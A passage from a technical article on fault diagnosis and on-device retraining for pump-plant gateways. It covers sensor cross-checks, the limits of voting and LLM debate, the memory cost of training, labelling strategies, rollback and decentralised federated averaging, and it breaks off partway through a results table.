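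Peers need something to check the card against, and the simplest option is a second sensor on the same machine. If two vibration sensors on one pump both register the change, the vibration has probably changed. If only one does, the fault is probably in that sensor or its connection. The check is weaker if the sensors share a cable or power supply, since a single fault there can affect both.

Energy and mass balances compare different kinds of measurement. The power a pump delivers to water equals the flow times the rise in pressure. At 50 litres a second and 3 bar, this is 15 kilowatts, so a motor that draws 20 kilowatts gives an efficiency of 75 percent. Suppose the flow meter's reading drops to 40 litres a second while the pressure and motor power stay the same. The apparent efficiency falls to 60 percent, so either the pump has deteriorated or one of the instruments is wrong. If the meters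 on the pipes downstream still add up to 50 litres a second, the pump's flow meter is probably wrong, because more water can't leave the pipes than entered them.

A third check compares sister machines, meaning machines of the same type under the same load. Each gateway subtracts the group's median reading from its own. This removes the effect of anything that changes all twelve pumps' readings equally, such as warmer water, but it also hides faults they share, such as those from a bad batch of grease.

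At the pump plant, the checks would narrow down the cause. Second sensors on the four pumps show the same shift, so the first sensors are probably working correctly. The eight other pumps, running at the same speed and load, have not changed, which rules out the water and the operating conditions. According to the maintenance log, the four pumps with alarms are exactly the four with new seals. Four pumps picked at random from the twelve would match the log only once in 495 times.

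This is strong evidence that the maintenance stop caused the change, but it doesn't prove that the pumps are healthy. The fitters might have misaligned all four shafts while they installed the seals. An energy balance might not reveal the damage, because early bearing wear hardly affects a pump's power use. A technician therefore has to inspect the pumps before the gateways retrain.

The diagnosis also depends on which sister machines are used for comparison. If one of the four pumps with new seals also has a failing bearing, all four would look unusual next to the eight unchanged pumps. Comparing the four with each other is more likely to identify the faulty one, although each pump then has only three others as a reference.

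### What a vote is worth

The gateways could also vote on the cause. Suppose three detectors are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The vote raises accuracy from 80 to 89.6 percent, and five such detectors would reach 94.2 percent. This gain depends on the detectors making errors independently. In the table below, the three detectors sometimes all give the same answer because they share a cause of error, and otherwise answer independently.

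| Share of cases in which all three answer alike because of a shared cause | Majority right | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 0.8% |
| Half | 84.8% | 10.4% |
| All | 80.0% | 20.0% |

When there is a shared cause in half the cases, the vote loses half its benefit and unanimous mistakes become thirteen times as common. The increase in unanimous mistakes is more dangerous than the lost benefit, because an operator would naturally treat three matching answers as almost certainly correct.

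The pump gateways can make the same error for several reasons. If they all run copies of one classifier, trained on the same recordings, the four with new seals will all wrongly vote for worn bearings. Sensors of one type may all read too high on a hot day, and devices from one supplier may share a software bug. Voting also lowers accuracy when each detector is usually wrong. If three independent detectors are each right 40 percent of the time, their majority is right only 35.2 percent of the time.

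Language models from different suppliers are less independent than they seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, so two good models from rival companies may still give the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a similar result from a small exploratory test, in which there were six questions out of 46 that all four models got wrong.

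A second vibration classifier therefore adds less to a vote than a different kind of evidence, such as a bearing temperature or an oil sample.

### Discussion between agents

Xue and colleagues suggest that agents with conflicting evidence could debate the cause over several rounds, within a time limit. Experiments with language models give little reason to expect debate alone to help much.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven test sets, then revise their answers after reading one another's. One copy alone averaged 72.1 percent. The best form of debate reached 73.8 percent, but a majority vote on the first answers reached 76.9 percent. The three methods ranked in the same order with a second model.

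Their explanation treats an agent's belief as a tally of answers. Suppose an agent's tally gives six points to "new seal", the correct cause, and four to "worn bearing", so its belief in the seal is 60 percent. It hears from a neighbour with the same beliefs, who answers "new seal" 60 percent of the time. Its average belief afterwards is

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

so on average the conversation has changed nothing. The model assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasons behind them. It also leaves out new evidence, which is what neighbouring gateways have to offer.

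In practice, sharing reasons can make agents less accurate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran debates between three agents, using different combinations of three small models. Debate was less accurate than a plain vote in 21 of 30 comparisons, though some of the differences were very small. One mixed group's accuracy fell from 40 to 28 percent on general-knowledge questions, as agents often abandoned right answers to agree with their peers. Debate helped in six of the ten comparisons on school mathematics, where a wrong step may be easier to spot. The questions were general and the models are now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to machine faults.

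Gateways should gain more from communicating when they hold different facts. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested this idea with LLM agents on 65 decision tasks. Each agent received some shared facts, which favoured a wrong answer, and one private fact. The agents needed to combine their private facts to find the right answer. Across 15 models, groups reached it 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, while single agents given all the facts reached it 80.7 percent of the time. The groups kept returning to the shared facts and settled on an answer too early, and larger groups did worse.

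The tasks were deliberately hard for agents with partial information, so the 30.1 percent figure does not predict results in ordinary diagnosis. But the pump plant fits the pattern well, because every gateway has the four classifiers' reports of worn bearings, while one gateway might hold the fitters' log and another the normal bearing temperatures. Li and colleagues found that a simple structured communication protocol improved results substantially. The plant could apply this with an incident card that has compulsory fields for recent maintenance, temperature and load. The gateways could also send all their evidence to one agent during a diagnosis, and the 80.7 percent figure supports this approach. Any gateway with enough memory could host that agent, so the plant would not need a permanent centre.

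A single agent with all the evidence can still weigh it badly. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Donghwan Kim (2026) tested seven current language models on data from 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant, with and without the diagnosis of a small statistical model trained on that plant. The language models alone were right 64.7 percent of the time and the statistical model 83.3 percent. When the language models were given the statistical model's diagnosis, they were right only 77.4 percent of the time. Choosing correctly between the language models' own diagnosis and the statistical model's whenever they differed would have given 92.8 percent.

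Most of the lost accuracy came from language models keeping their own wrong diagnoses. The combined answer was wrong in 140 of the 295 cases where only the statistical model was right, compared with 15 of the 99 where only the language model was right. Telling the models to weigh both sources did not help, and reminding them of their own first diagnosis lowered accuracy to 72.2 percent. This is a single-author study of one simulated plant, and the statistical model was chosen partly because it disagreed with the language models often enough to study. Even so, a plant that already has a good fault classifier should test whether adding a language model makes its diagnoses worse.

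An agent may also name the right cause without gathering the evidence to confirm it. GPT-5 did this in about three in ten cases in *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a test of fault-finding in cloud software. To address this, *Agentic4PDM* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) lets language models choose which measurements to make, while a fixed program decides which results can support a diagnosis. The program first tests each measuring tool on labelled examples of the possible faults. It counts a result as support only if the tool passed that test, however confident the language model is.

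Nguyen and colleagues report better average scores than the competing methods on bearing and motor faults, including on a test set from an industrial customer. But their agents analyse signals from one machine at a time, so the result does not show that neighbouring devices can diagnose a fault together. The system also always chooses a diagnosis from the conditions it has examples of. For a pump with an unfamiliar seal, that diagnosis could well be wrong. The useful output would be the program's separate note that the diagnosis had failed its checks, which should prompt a technician to inspect the pump.

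## Retraining a model on the device

If a technician confirms that the four pumps with new seals are sound, the pumps' gateways can retrain their classifiers on the new vibration. Retraining takes more memory than running the classifiers, and the smallest devices may not have enough.

### Why training needs more memory

A neural network is a chain of layers. To classify a reading, the device multiplies the input by the first layer's parameters, passes the results, called activations, to the second layer, and repeats the process through the last layer. A device that only runs the network can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them.

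Training adds a backward pass. The device compares the network's answer with the label and calculates a loss, L, which measures the error. It then works back through the layers to find the gradient, meaning how much L would change if each parameter changed slightly, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers L. For a layer that computes Y = WX from its input X and parameters W, *TrainDeeploy* (2026) gives two backward calculations:

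∂L/∂W = ΔXᵀ and ∂L/∂X = WᵀΔ, where Δ = ∂L/∂Y

The device uses ΔXᵀ to adjust the layer's parameters and WᵀΔ to pass the error to the previous layer. Training therefore takes about three times as many multiplications as running the network. The device must also keep each layer's input, X, until the backward pass reaches that layer, because it needs X to compute ΔXᵀ. The optimiser, the rule that sets the size of each step, may need more memory. Adam, a popular optimiser, stores two running averages for every parameter.

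Ellis (2026), in *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller*, describes a network small enough that its size can be calculated by hand. It sorts 64-by-64-pixel colour images into three classes and stores each number in four bytes.

| Stored item | Numbers | Kilobytes | Needed to run the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 20,595 | 82 | Yes |
| Input and activations | 38,239 | 153 | Yes |
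| Gradients | 20,595 | 82 | No |
| Adam's running averages | 41,190 | 165 | No |
| Errors passed back between layers | 25,948 | 104 | No |
| Total | 146,567 | 586 | 235 KB |

The 235 KB matches Ellis's figure for running the network. His figure for training is about 750 KB, so buffers missing from the table must take up the rest. The microcontroller has 512 KB of internal memory, which is enough to run the network but not to train it this way. Ellis uses 8 MB of additional memory on the board.

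### Ways to save memory

The device can save memory by leaving some layers unchanged. If Ellis's network updated only its last layer, the backward pass would stop there and training would need about 435 KB instead of 586 KB. The saving is modest because the last layer holds 98 percent of the parameters, so the gradients and running averages hardly shrink.

Updating only the biases, the constants that each layer adds to its results, saves far more memory. A bias's gradient depends on Δ and not on X, so the device does not have to store the layers' inputs. Training would then fit in about 200 KB, though only 15 numbers in the whole network could change. (Both estimates assume that the program reuses the memory of activations it no longer needs.) *TinyUDE* (2026) describes a compromise in which engineers freeze the existing weights and train the biases along with small added modules.

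Lower precision also saves memory, and storing every number in two bytes would halve the total to 293 KB. One byte would halve it again, but rounding can then stop the learning. An 8-bit parameter that covers the range from −1 to 1 can change only in steps of about 0.008, while Adam at Ellis's settings changes a parameter by roughly 0.0003 at a time, so each change would round to zero. This is why training generally needs 16- or 32-bit floating-point numbers, as *TrainDeeploy* notes, even though many devices run their networks on low-precision integers.

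With recomputation, the device stores only some activations and calculates the others again during the backward pass. In a network of 100 equally large layers, it could store the activations of every tenth layer and recompute the rest ten layers at a time, which takes memory for about 20 layers' activations instead of 100. This adds roughly one forward pass, or a third more computation. Ellis's network has too few layers to save much memory this way.

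In *On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory* (2022), Ji Lin and colleagues trained an image network within 256 KB of working memory and 1 MB of flash storage. Their system used low-precision arithmetic, updated only selected parts of the network, and prepared the backward pass when the program was built rather than while it ran. It used less than a thousandth of the memory that standard training software did and matched its accuracy on a test task for small devices.

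### What current devices can train

Four years later, *TinyUDE* still calls on-device training "far less developed" than running finished networks on microcontrollers. Ellis's board, which costs 15 to 40 dollars, completes 20 passes through about 90 pictures in nine minutes and uses 0.07 watt-hours. Accuracy on pictures kept out of training is typically 67 to 78 percent, but there are only nine of them, so seven right answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 40 to 97 percent. Ellis, who teaches robotics at a high school, designed the system for education and says equivalent models trained on ordinary computers usually do better.

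*BioTrain* (2026) adapts networks to a person's brain and eye-movement signals by training every layer on GAP9, a chip that draws less than 50 milliwatts. For the brain signals, peak activation memory is 0.67 MB, compared with 5.4 MB for the conventional method. This eightfold saving matches the batch size of eight, so it probably comes from processing the samples one at a time. The reported workload and speed imply that a session of 8,000 training samples lasts about eight minutes, and a small battery could power about 211 such sessions. In the best case, accuracy rose by 35 percent over the unadapted networks.

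Engineers working with battery-powered sensors would like to know how much energy a network will use before they choose it. *Design-Time Optimization of Deep Neural Networks for Intermittent Learning on Microcontrollers* (2026) measures the energy use of individual layers and fits a model that predicts it for new layers.

On a Raspberry Pi Zero 2, which is a little smaller than a typical gateway, *TinyTrain* (2023) trained selected layers of an image network in 10 minutes, compared with two hours for the whole network. Accuracy was also 3.6 to 5.0 percent higher. When there are few training examples, it can apparently be better to leave most of a network unchanged.

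Tests with industrial data often leave out training on the device. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), a benchmark for industrial inspection, measured how well models run on two small boards but did all its training on a powerful desktop graphics card.

Correct labels are much scarcer than memory on the pump gateways, so memory should not be the main obstacle to retraining. The parameters, gradients and running averages of a 50,000-parameter classifier take up 800 KB, and even the smallest gateway has over a thousand times that much memory.

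### Labels when nobody is present

*TinyMLOps* (2022) points out that edge devices may operate without anyone nearby, so their data stay completely unlabelled. Labels requested from users are also likely to be of low quality.

The best labels come from inspections, but they arrive late. If a technician opens a pump on Friday and finds a healthy bearing, the gateway can label the whole week's readings "healthy", because a worn bearing does not recover by itself. If the bearing is worn, nobody knows when the wear began, so only the latest readings can safely be labeled "worn". The gateway has to store the readings until the inspection. Raw vibration data at 1.2 MB a minute would take up 52 GB in 30 days, while a summary of 100 numbers a minute would take up only 17 MB.

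Pseudo-labels, here the classifier's own confident answers, make it possible to retrain the model without a technician labeling the data. This can work while the model is still mostly right, but it makes the model worse once most of its answers are wrong.

For example, a simple classifier might use only the strength of the vibration. Healthy pumps average 3 millimetres a second and worn ones 7, so the classifier puts its border halfway between, at 5. When it retrains, it recalculates each class's average from the latest pseudo-labels, or keeps the old average if the class has no new readings. All the pumps are healthy, but the new seals raise every reading by the same amount.

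| Increase from the seals | Healthy pumps now average | Pseudo-label | Border after retraining | Correct border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | "Healthy" (right) | 5.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | "Bearing worn" (wrong) | 4.5 | 8 |

After the larger increase, retraining moves the border in the wrong direction. The average reading ends up further from the border, so the classifier assigns the wrong label with higher confidence. Keeping only the most confident pseudo-labels would not help.

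A larger teacher model on the plant server could label the readings used to retrain the small model on the gateway. This helps if the teacher's training data included the new seals, or if it uses other evidence such as bearing temperature. A teacher trained on the same vibration recordings will probably make the same mistake, and the small model will copy it. A mistake repeated for every pump with a new seal does more damage than scattered mistakes, which partly cancel out during training.

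### Choosing which readings to label

When inspections are scarce, it seems sensible to use them on readings flagged by a drift detector. Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, tested this idea on a classifier that recognises 21 types of connected device, such as smart speakers and cameras, from their network traffic. They trained it on the last three months of 2021 and followed it through 2022 and 2023, with about 3.4 million connections. Each week they tested the current version, labelled some of the week's connections, added them to the training data and retrained.

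Their detector learns the usual range of each measurement for each device type. It flags a connection if any measurement falls outside the range for the type the classifier assigned. When the researchers labelled every connection, retraining restored almost all the lost accuracy but required about 33,000 labels a week. They then tried methods that needed fewer labels.

| Connections labelled | Share of all connections | Average F1 |
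|---|---|---|
| Those the detector flagged | 2.66% | 0.917 |
| Random, as many each week as the detector flagged | 10.15% | 0.965 |
| Random, fixed share | 0.1% | 0.897 |
| Those with the lowest confidence | 0.1% | 0.885 |
| Random, share adjusted to the amount of drift | 0.083% | 0.893 |

The first two rows are not a fair comparison because random selection received almost four times as many labels. When the detector learned only from its own flagged samples, it flagged fewer and fewer connections and missed more of the new behaviour. The two rows at 0.1 percent are a fairer comparison because both methods received the same number of labels. There, random selection did slightly better than choosing the least confident cases.

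Retraining on flagged samples may not help if they come from only one part of a device's new traffic. This happened with the Google Nest Mini, a smart speaker. Its F1 score fell from 0.938 to 0.446 in the week from 30 July 2022, and was only 0.389 the following week, after retraining on the flagged connections.

The detector can only flag what looks unusual for the type that the classifier has assigned. If a connection from the Nest Mini falls within the normal range of another speaker, the detector doesn't flag it, so it never receives a label. Similarly, the new seals at the pump plant might push full-speed readings outside every known range but low-speed readings into the usual range for worn bearings. A classifier retrained on the flagged readings would then learn the new full-speed readings but continue to raise false alarms at low speed.

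Azizi and colleagues recommend using the detector to decide how many samples to label and choosing the samples at random. The evidence for random choice is better than the evidence for adjusting the number. In the last row of the table, the adjusted share saves 17 percent of the labels and lowers accuracy very little. But random labelling at about 0.05 percent gave an F1 of 0.880, and linear interpolation between that and the result at 0.1 percent gives 0.891 for the adjusted share. The difference between this estimate and the measured F1 of 0.893 is well within the variation between repeated runs.

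### Keeping what the model already knew

A network can lose old skills when it learns from new data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. If all the new readings come from healthy pumps, the network can score perfectly on them by classifying every reading as "healthy", so training on them doesn't penalise it for losing the ability to detect a worn bearing.

Learning continuously from a stream makes this worse, because similar readings arrive one after another. *Hypnos* (2026) proposes that battery-powered devices make small updates that need little computation during use, and that a charger with more memory and computing power consolidates them later. A vibration sensor and its gateway could share the work in a similar way.

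The most direct remedy is replay, in which the device stores old recordings and mixes them into the new training data. A thousand vibration summaries of 100 numbers each take up 400 KB, and a thousand pictures of the size Ellis uses take up 12 MB. Azizi and colleagues kept all their labelled data and retrained on the whole set each time. Even if every connection were labelled, at 22 numbers each, the set would take up about 320 MB, which a gateway could hold.

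Replayed examples can also contradict new ones. A healthy pump with a new seal may produce the same vibration pattern as an old recording labelled "bearing worn". More training can't resolve this conflict, so the classifier needs another input, such as the seal type.

Engineers can instead penalise changes to important parameters. One well-known method, elastic weight consolidation, trains the network on

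L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a parameter, θᵢ* is its value before retraining, and Fᵢ is an estimate of how much the old task depends on that parameter. A larger λ protects old skills better but limits how much the network can learn from new data. The device stores two extra numbers per parameter, or 165 KB for Ellis's network, and needs no old recordings once it has the estimates. But the estimates are based on the network as it was before retraining, so they become less reliable as the parameters change.

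A separate adapter leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a few trainable ones for the new condition. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million parameters. An adapter that passes the same inputs through four intermediate values has 4 × (1,000 + 1,000) = 8,000 parameters, or 32 KB at four bytes each. The four pumps with new seals would use the adapter and the other eight would not. Switching it off restores the old model exactly. Someone has to record which pump has which seal, or a gateway may apply the adapter to the wrong pump.

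Adapters are nearly essential for retraining language models on a gateway. Training all the parameters of a four-billion-parameter model with Adam takes about 48 GB of memory before counting activations. Each parameter needs two bytes for its value, two for its gradient and eight for Adam's running averages.

### Correcting a detector without training it

Some detectors can improve without changing their parameters. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) uses PatchCore, a method for finding defects in product photographs. A fixed image network divides each photograph into 784 patches and describes each patch with 1,536 numbers. A memory bank stores these descriptions for patches from good products. PatchCore measures how far each patch of a new photograph is from its nearest neighbours in the bank, and it reports a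 defect if the largest distance exceeds a threshold.

When an inspector marks a false alarm as "normal", the system adds that photograph's patches to the bank, so similar products are more likely to pass. Adding all 784 patches made results worse in four of 15 product categories that already had a full bank, because redundant patches disturbed previously correct decisions. To prevent this, a gate admits only patches that are further from the bank than the typical patch of a good product.

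With the gate, four categories improved, one became significantly worse and ten showed no significant change. For toothbrushes, the chance that a random defective item scores higher than a random good one rose from 82.6 to 92.7 percent. The method helped more when the bank started with only ten photographs. Twelve categories improved, none became significantly worse, and the corrections closed a median of 66 percent of the gap to a full bank.

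The method corrects only false alarms. When the inspector reported a missed defect, the system deleted nearby entries from the bank, which did not help in the test on toothbrushes. A similar bank of vibration summaries might stop false alarms on sound pumps with new seals, but it would not help the classifier find a bearing that wears out quietly. Abbas and colleagues tested only photographs, so even the use against false alarms on pumps is a guess.

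The bank can grow to 12,000 patches, or 74 MB at four bytes per number, which suits a gateway but not a microcontroller. The tests used a simulated inspector that always gave the right answer. If a real inspector passed a defective product, up to 784 of its patches could enter the bank as normal examples. A bank built from ten photographs starts with only 78 patches, so a single error could do the most damage in this setting, which also gave the best results.

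### Accepting or rejecting the new version

Abbas and colleagues also found that a correction can appear to succeed while making the detector worse. In every category that deteriorated, accuracy on the reviewed photographs still rose because the bank now contained patches from those photographs. The decline appeared only on photographs not used in the corrections. A retrained pump classifier needs a similar independent test, with pass marks that engineers set before training begins.

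The gateway needs two sets of held-out cases. The first contains readings from inspected pumps with new seals. Engineers should hold out whole pumps or whole days, because successive minutes are often nearly identical and a model trained on one would easily classify the other. The second contains old recordings of worn bearings, which the gateway must never use for training or replay. The new version should raise fewer false alarms than the old one on the first set and miss no more faults on the second. Small sets are weak evidence, since a classifier that recognises all of 30 old faults could still have a true miss rate of almost one in ten.

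Even a large set of old faults does not include a worn bearing in a pump with a new seal, because the plant has not recorded one yet. The classifier could therefore pass both tests and still miss this fault. Until the plant has such recordings, it needs another safeguard for these pumps, such as a temperature alarm or more frequent inspections.

The retrained model then runs on trial alongside the old one, using the same live readings, but only the old model's answers lead to action. Technicians inspect the pumps on which the models disagree, and a random few on which they agree, since both models may be wrong. The trial should last long enough to cover the usual speeds and loads. There will be pressure to cut it short, because the old model keeps raising false alarms in the meantime.

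If the trial goes well, the plant installs the new version on one of the four pumps and waits before it updates the others, so that an undiscovered fault affects only one machine. The PLC's speed limits and the separate safety function stay in force throughout. These precautions do not settle whether a machine with a safety certificate may accept such an update.

Rollback requires a complete copy of the old version and a list of conditions for returning to it, such as a missed fault, an unexpected number of alarms or a crash. It has to work without a network and even if the new version fails to start. Ellis's board has a simple form of rollback. It can keep one set of parameters in permanent memory and store retrained ones on a removable card. At start-up, the board loads the card's parameters if there are any, and removing the card restores the built-in set. The board doesn't test the card's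 parameters before loading them, so they have to pass the acceptance test first.

Power can also fail halfway through an update. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) discusses two protections for devices without batteries: saving progress at checkpoints and using a fault-tolerant bootloader, the small program that starts the device. Edge devices commonly write the new model into spare memory and switch to it only when the copy is complete and intact.

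Returning to the old version also brings back its mistakes. At the pump plant, the false alarms would resume, and technicians would have to check them until a better version was ready. The gateway must delete any pseudo-labels that the withdrawn version produced, or the next round of training will include its errors.

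## Retraining together without a central server

Each gateway with a new seal has few labelled readings of its own, because technicians can inspect only a limited number of pumps. If the four gateways combine what they learn, each benefits from the inspections of all four pumps. The usual method is to average their models' parameters.

### Averaging on a server

Brendan McMahan and colleagues published the standard method, federated averaging, in 2017. The server sends the current model to a set of devices, each device trains it for a while on its own data, and the devices send back their new parameters. The server then calculates

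θ = Σ (nₖ/n) θₖ

where θₖ stands for the parameters from device k, nₖ is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total for all devices.

The simple classifier compares vibration strength with a single threshold, which should be 8 millimetres a second for pumps with new seals. Suppose the four gateways arrive at thresholds of 7.4, 8.0, 8.9 and 7.7 because each has only a few readings. If they all used the same number of readings, the server returns 8.0, which is correct. If the first gateway used three times as many readings as each of the others, the server returns 7.8.

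Devices can easily do this arithmetic themselves, but the server also determines when a round starts, which devices take part and which version is current. A group without a server needs other ways to determine these things.

### Averaging with neighbours

In decentralised gradient descent, each device averages its neighbours' parameters with its own and takes a training step:

θᵢ(new) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ θⱼ − μ gᵢ

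The sum covers device i and its neighbours, and aᵢⱼ is the weight device i gives to device j. The gradient gᵢ comes from device i's own data, and μ sets the step size. The first term draws the models together, and the second fits each one to local data. *Decentralized collaborative continual learning* (Zgheib, Antonini and Nassif, 2026) reverses the order, with devices training first and then averaging the results.

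Suppose the four gateways form a ring, A–B–C–D–A, and each gives a weight of one third to itself and to each of its two neighbours.

| Gateway | Border before | Values averaged | Border after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.4 | 7.7, 7.4, 8.0 | 7.7 |
| B | 8.0 | 7.4, 8.0, 8.9 | 8.1 |
| C | 8.9 | 8.0, 8.9, 7.7 | 8.2 |
| D | 7.7 | 8.9, 7.7, 7.4 | 8.0 |

One round reduces the gap between the highest and lowest borders from 1.5 to 0.5, and the group's average stays at 8.0. Each gateway then takes its training step. If gateway A's readings give a gradient of −2 and μ is 0.05, its border moves from 7.7 to 7.8.

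The average stays at 8.0 because the weights each gateway gives add up to one, and so do the weights it receives. If gateways with different numbers of neighbours all took plain averages, the better-connected ones would influence the result more. Zgheib and colleagues avoid this with the Metropolis rule. Two neighbours give each other a weight of 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger of their two neighbour counts, and each device keeps the remaining weight for itself.

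The shape of the network determines how quickly the devices agree. The speed depends on the eigenvalues of the table of weights. One eigenvalue is always 1 and corresponds to the average that the devices preserve. The next largest in absolute value, ρ, limits how much disagreement can remain after each round of averaging. In the ring of four, ρ is 1/3. The figures below are for all twelve gateways, with equal weights and no training steps.

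| Network of twelve gateways | ρ | Rounds to reduce disagreement to 1% | Messages per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, two neighbours each | 0.91 | 50 | 24 |
| Ring, four neighbours each | 0.75 | 16 | 48 |
| Every gateway linked to every other | 0 | 1 | 132 |

Linking every gateway to every other is practical for twelve devices but not for thousands. A ring breaks more easily than a fully linked network, because two failed connections split it into two parts, which may settle on different models. Even in an intact network, the models never match completely while the devices keep training, because each local step makes them diverge again.

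Gossip learning does not use common rounds. When a gateway is ready, it exchanges models with one neighbour, and both keep the average. If gateways B and C exchanged models first, both would have a border of 8.45. A slow gateway does not delay the others, but a lost message can shift the result. If C stored the average and B did not, the group's average would fall from 8.0 to about 7.9.

### One average for two kinds of pump

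Agreeing on one model is harmful if the devices need different ones. The eight unchanged pumps need a border of 5 and the four with new seals need 8, so the average for all twelve is (8 × 5 + 4 × 8)/12 = 6. Assume each pump's readings have a standard deviation of 1.

| Pump | Average reading | Wrong answers with its own group's border | Wrong answers with the shared border of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
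| Unchanged, healthy | 3 | 2% | 0.1% |
| Unchanged, worn | 7 | 2% | 16% |
| New seal, healthy | 6 | 2% | 50% |
| New seal, worn | 10 | 2% | Almost none |

The shared model raises a false alarm on half the readings from healthy pumps with new seals. It also misses worn bearings in the unchanged pumps, whose classifiers worked well before the gateways averaged them. More rounds of averaging would only bring every gateway closer to 6. A model that took the seal type as an input could suit both groups. Otherwise, each gateway needs to average only with others whose conditions have changed in a similar way.

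### Grouping devices by drift

The maintenance log would show the right groups at the pump plant, but many changes leave no such record. Without one, a device could test other devices' models on its own data and join the devices whose models work best. Peng, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Federated Learning under Concept Drift*, criticise one such method because every device has to test several models at each step. This would take little computation for twelve pump classifiers, but for large image models, designers look for ways to test fewer candidates.

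He, Kossmann and colleagues (2025), in *ECCO*, use time and place to narrow it for video cameras:

1. A camera that detects drift sends the server the time, its location, some sample frames and a copy of its model.
2. The server looks for groups that reported drift at about the same time and place, and tests their models on the new frames.
3. The camera joins the group whose model does best, provided that this model is at least as accurate as the camera's own. Otherwise it starts a new group.
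4. A large model on the server labels the frames, and the server trains one small model for each group.
5. The server regularly retests the shared model on each camera's frames. If the accuracy for one camera has dropped sharply, it removes that camera and looks for a better group.

In one simulation, three vehicles drove into a city and shared a model until one entered a tunnel. The server then gave that vehicle's camera its own model.

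He and colleagues compared ECCO with three systems that train a separate model for each camera: a basic one and two earlier research systems, Ekya and RECL. With six traffic cameras and the same computing power and bandwidth, ECCO was 6.7 to 16.6 percent more accurate at detecting objects and 9.3 to 18.1 percent more accurate at tracing their outlines. In a simulated town, it could serve 3.3 times as many cameras as RECL at the same accuracy. Sharing a model improved accuracy by up to 11.9 percent for three cameras with overlapping views, but hardly at all for three that filmed different scenes.

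Small groups can also get less computing time than large ones. RECL's rule maximises total accuracy, so it favours a group of three cameras over a single camera, and in a test with drones it left the smaller group up to 23 points behind. ECCO gives extra weight to the group with the lowest accuracy, which would help keep the eight unchanged pumps from taking computing time that the four changed pumps need.

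ECCO depends on its server for grouping, labelling and training, so the cameras only detect drift, send video and run the finished model. The researchers emulated the cameras in software and simulated the network. The design looks usable for a factory's cameras if the plant has a server with graphics processors. It would be harder to use for vibration data, because the server would need a large model that already recognises worn bearings behind the new seals.

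*DriftGuard* (Han, Wu and Varghese, 2026) retrains models on the devices themselves. Each model has a shared part, common to all devices, and a local part, common to one group of devices. In the shared part, switches called gates select which of several sub-networks process an image. Each device sends the server a summary of its gate settings and its recent accuracy. Devices with similar images tend to use similar sub-networks, so the server groups devices whose gate summaries are similar. If a group's accuracy falls below a threshold, only that group retrains its local part. If the average accuracy of all devices falls too low, they all retrain the shared part.

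The tests compared DriftGuard with five alternatives, using 20 devices and three sets of images over 30 time steps, with two or three devices starting to drift at each step. Two of the alternatives retrained whole models, two retrained models with shared and personal parts, and one kept a separate model for each group. In a test with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, all six methods reached about 60 percent accuracy, and DriftGuard needed 57 percent less computation than the alternative that needed the least.

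The claimed saving of up to 83 percent is relative to the separate-model method, which reached only 52 percent accuracy in that test, compared with 60 percent for DriftGuard. In another test, on handwritten digits, three alternatives needed less computation than DriftGuard but were less accurate. Han and colleagues also ran DriftGuard on 20 Raspberry Pi 4 computers, the closest hardware to a fleet of gateways used with any of these systems. There it reduced retraining time by at most 20 percent compared with the least demanding alternative.

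Labels are a bigger obstacle than hardware. DriftGuard measures accuracy on recent data, and in the tests every device received 30 labelled images at each step. A pump gateway that gets one inspection a day could not supply up-to-date accuracy figures. DriftGuard also needs a server to group the devices, start the retraining and average the results.

*C2FL* (Domini, Aguzzi and colleagues, 2026) removes the fixed server. Each device has a priority number and passes messages about possible leaders to its neighbours. It follows the leader with the highest priority within a set distance. The leader collects its group's models, averages them as a federated server would and sends back the result. If the leader fails or a device moves away, the devices choose again. The failure of a single machine would therefore not end all learning, although each group depends on one device at a time.

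A device that has just entered a new region keeps most of its own model. In its s-th round there, it weights the group's model by s/30, up to 0.3, and its own model by the remainder. It also replays stored examples from earlier regions.

Domini and colleagues simulated 50 devices that classified handwritten characters in four regions, and ten of them moved to a new region every 30 rounds. C2FL gave the mobile devices the highest total accuracy across the four regions, but the paper reports the results only as curves. Most of the improvement came from the stored examples, and joint training without them was only moderately better than training alone. Unlike real devices, the simulated ones could store an unlimited number of examples.

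The system groups devices by distance, on the assumption that nearby devices receive similar data. This may suit temperature sensors in different halls. At the pump plant, however, a pump with a new seal might stand between two pumps without one, so the gateways would have to group pumps by seal type instead.

### Learning new conditions without forgetting old ones

Joint training can worsen forgetting. Zgheib and colleagues tested this with 20 simulated devices that had to distinguish handwritten letters from digits. Their method needs neither a server nor a leader. They created ten tasks by rearranging the pixels differently for each. Each device trained on the current task, kept a random selection of past examples and averaged its model with its neighbours'. During later tasks, the stored examples also counted towards the loss, with less weight for older tasks.

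| Training | Average accuracy on all ten tasks at the end | Average change on earlier tasks since learning them |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no stored examples | 61.6% | −6.3 points |
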